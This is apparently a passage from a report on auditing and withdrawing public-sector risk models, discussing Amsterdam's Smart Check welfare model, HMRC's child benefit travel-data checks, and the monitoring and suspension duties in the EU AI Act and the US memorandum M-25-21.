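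That last result is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the warning thresholds using data from all nine years, which a bank in 2012 would not have had. They also treated each year's defaults as known by the next year, although a borrower may default several years into a loan. They put the total cost of the policy at 12 units, but its three updates (one retraining at five units and two recalibrations at one unit each) add up to seven. The study gives some support for updating a model when there is evidence of a problem, but not for any particular trigger.

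An office should run the old and new models on the same randomly audited cases before it switches, because a retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces.

An agency should withdraw a model when the model's basic rule is false, when nobody can obtain trustworthy data on outcomes, or when the model is harming people faster than anyone can repair it. Withdrawal works only if something can take the model's place. Michigan's hospitals could pause their sepsis alerts because nurses and doctors were still watching the patients. A welfare office that switches off its poverty score still has to decide whom to pay next month, and a state that has dismissed its caseworkers has no older process to return to. That state would need to keep a simple substitute ready, such as paying everyone who received aid the month before until the model is repaired.

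### Amsterdam's live test

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications and tested it carefully, but still found serious problems when it went live. The model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about an applicant, such as income, assets and housing, to select applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) describes the code and test results that the city gave to reporters.

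The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. After developers changed the weights of the training cases, most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared.

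In *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for the model, the city stated that the model could judge better than a staff member which applications to investigate, and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In the summer of 2023, the city used Smart Check on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased instead of decreasing, and the share that found a real problem was barely higher than under the old process. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

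A base-rate shift probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data were "investigation-worthy", but the old process had sent only about 7% of people to investigators. If 7% was also the true share of investigation-worthy cases, a score of 0.56, the model's threshold, meant a risk of only about 9%, by the odds calculation used earlier for a tax return. The shift was there from the first day of use, and a higher threshold would have dealt with it.

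It would not explain why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports had difficulty identifying what caused the deterioration. The applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in 2021, or the reweighting may have fitted the older cases too closely. Staff also used judgement to decide which applications deserved investigation, so their standards may have changed. The reported differences have no margins of error, and some of the reversal could be due to chance.

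The city made the cause harder to find by completely replacing the old process during the pilot. If it had randomly assigned half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, it could have compared their errors on similar people in the same months. Amsterdam still did more than most. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

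### The UK child benefit checks

The British tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants in 2025 because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. More than half were entitled to the money or had payroll records showing that they worked in the UK. The errors came from failures of data and procedure rather than a drifting model. The process used no risk score, and HMRC says staff, not software, made the decisions. The case is still relevant because a successful test gave officials confidence in the process, which they then changed.

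*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes a 2024 pilot. The Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants against airline passenger data and identified those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew the data were unreliable because they included people who had booked flights but not taken them. Experienced staff therefore checked payroll records for signs of a current UK job before opening an enquiry. Of the 3,656 people whose payments HMRC then suspended, 61% were ineligible.

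HMRC made three changes before the full launch in August 2025.

- It moved the payroll check to the end of the process, because the experienced staff were not available and temporary staff could not do it.
- It sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which it had not tested.
- The travel data now covered five years instead of 12 months. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC found out only after the launch.

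HMRC did not notice the longer period at first because the Home Office was matching about the same share of claimants as before. An input monitor that tracked this rate would have missed the change too.

Some claimants had flown out and come home by ferry or train, which the data did not cover. Others had flown from Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin and across the land border. The longer period also made it more likely that HMRC would question someone about an absence that had ended before the child was born.

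The first clear sign of trouble was a rise in phone calls. The calls HMRC handled were equal to 4% of its open enquiries in the week of 15 September and 13% two weeks later. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, and it stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It suspended more than 14,000 further payments between the week when calls reached 13% and the end of October. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* credits articles by The Detail and the Guardian with exposing the errors.

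The table gives the results for everyone whose case HMRC investigated, as of April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Cleared by payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Still open | 0% | 3% |

The Detail put the families wrongly affected at more than 17,000, while the two groups of cleared claimants in the audit report add up to 14,156. Even the lower number may include some people who were not entitled. HMRC had begun letting claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably made it easier to pass. The later payroll check was also simpler than the original and favoured the claimant. At the pilot's rate, the original check would have spared about 3,000 people, so dropping it accounts for only part of the harm.

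A small audit could have caught the problem before HMRC scaled up in mid-September. In the pilot, 39% of the people whose payments it suspended were eligible. Resolving about 50 randomly chosen cases would have been enough to detect a rise to 59%, and HMRC had opened about 1,500 by the end of August. It had no target for claimants' experience and no single official responsible for the scheme. Staff decided at a workshop to remove the check, without a formal assessment of the possible effects.

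HMRC corrected its course within weeks by bringing back a payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It still estimates savings of £60 million from the first rollout. When it restarted in March 2026, it opened only 50 enquiries a week, had a separate team check every case, and gave people at least a month to reply before stopping their money. The time to reply matters most if the data are wrong again, because an eligible family picked by mistake can now send in its paperwork before it loses any income.

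### Who must monitor, and who can stop a system

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides responsibility for an AI system between the provider, who develops it, and the deployer, who uses it. A government that builds and uses its own model is both. For "high-risk" systems, which include many that decide on public benefits or assist police and courts, the provider must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Those people must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output and to stop the system.

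A deployer that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the national regulator. The regulator can order a correction or take the system off the market.

Most of this is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

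The main American rule is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such a system before use, monitor it afterwards, train the staff who oversee it and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that falls short of these requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical work.

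The memorandum applies to the VA but not to state unemployment offices, county child-welfare agencies or the state courts that use pretrial scores. A later administration can also replace it without a vote in Congress.

Both sets of rules depend on someone noticing that a model has become less accurate, and neither specifies how far precision may fall before an office must act. They also leave out systems that don't count as AI. The European definition excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it would probably exclude a European version of the child benefit checks, which matched two lists and left the rest to staff.

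Neither text requires random audits of cases that the model did not flag. An American agency could probably comply by reviewing flagged cases every year, and a European one by following its supplier's instructions, without ever checking anyone the model did not flag.
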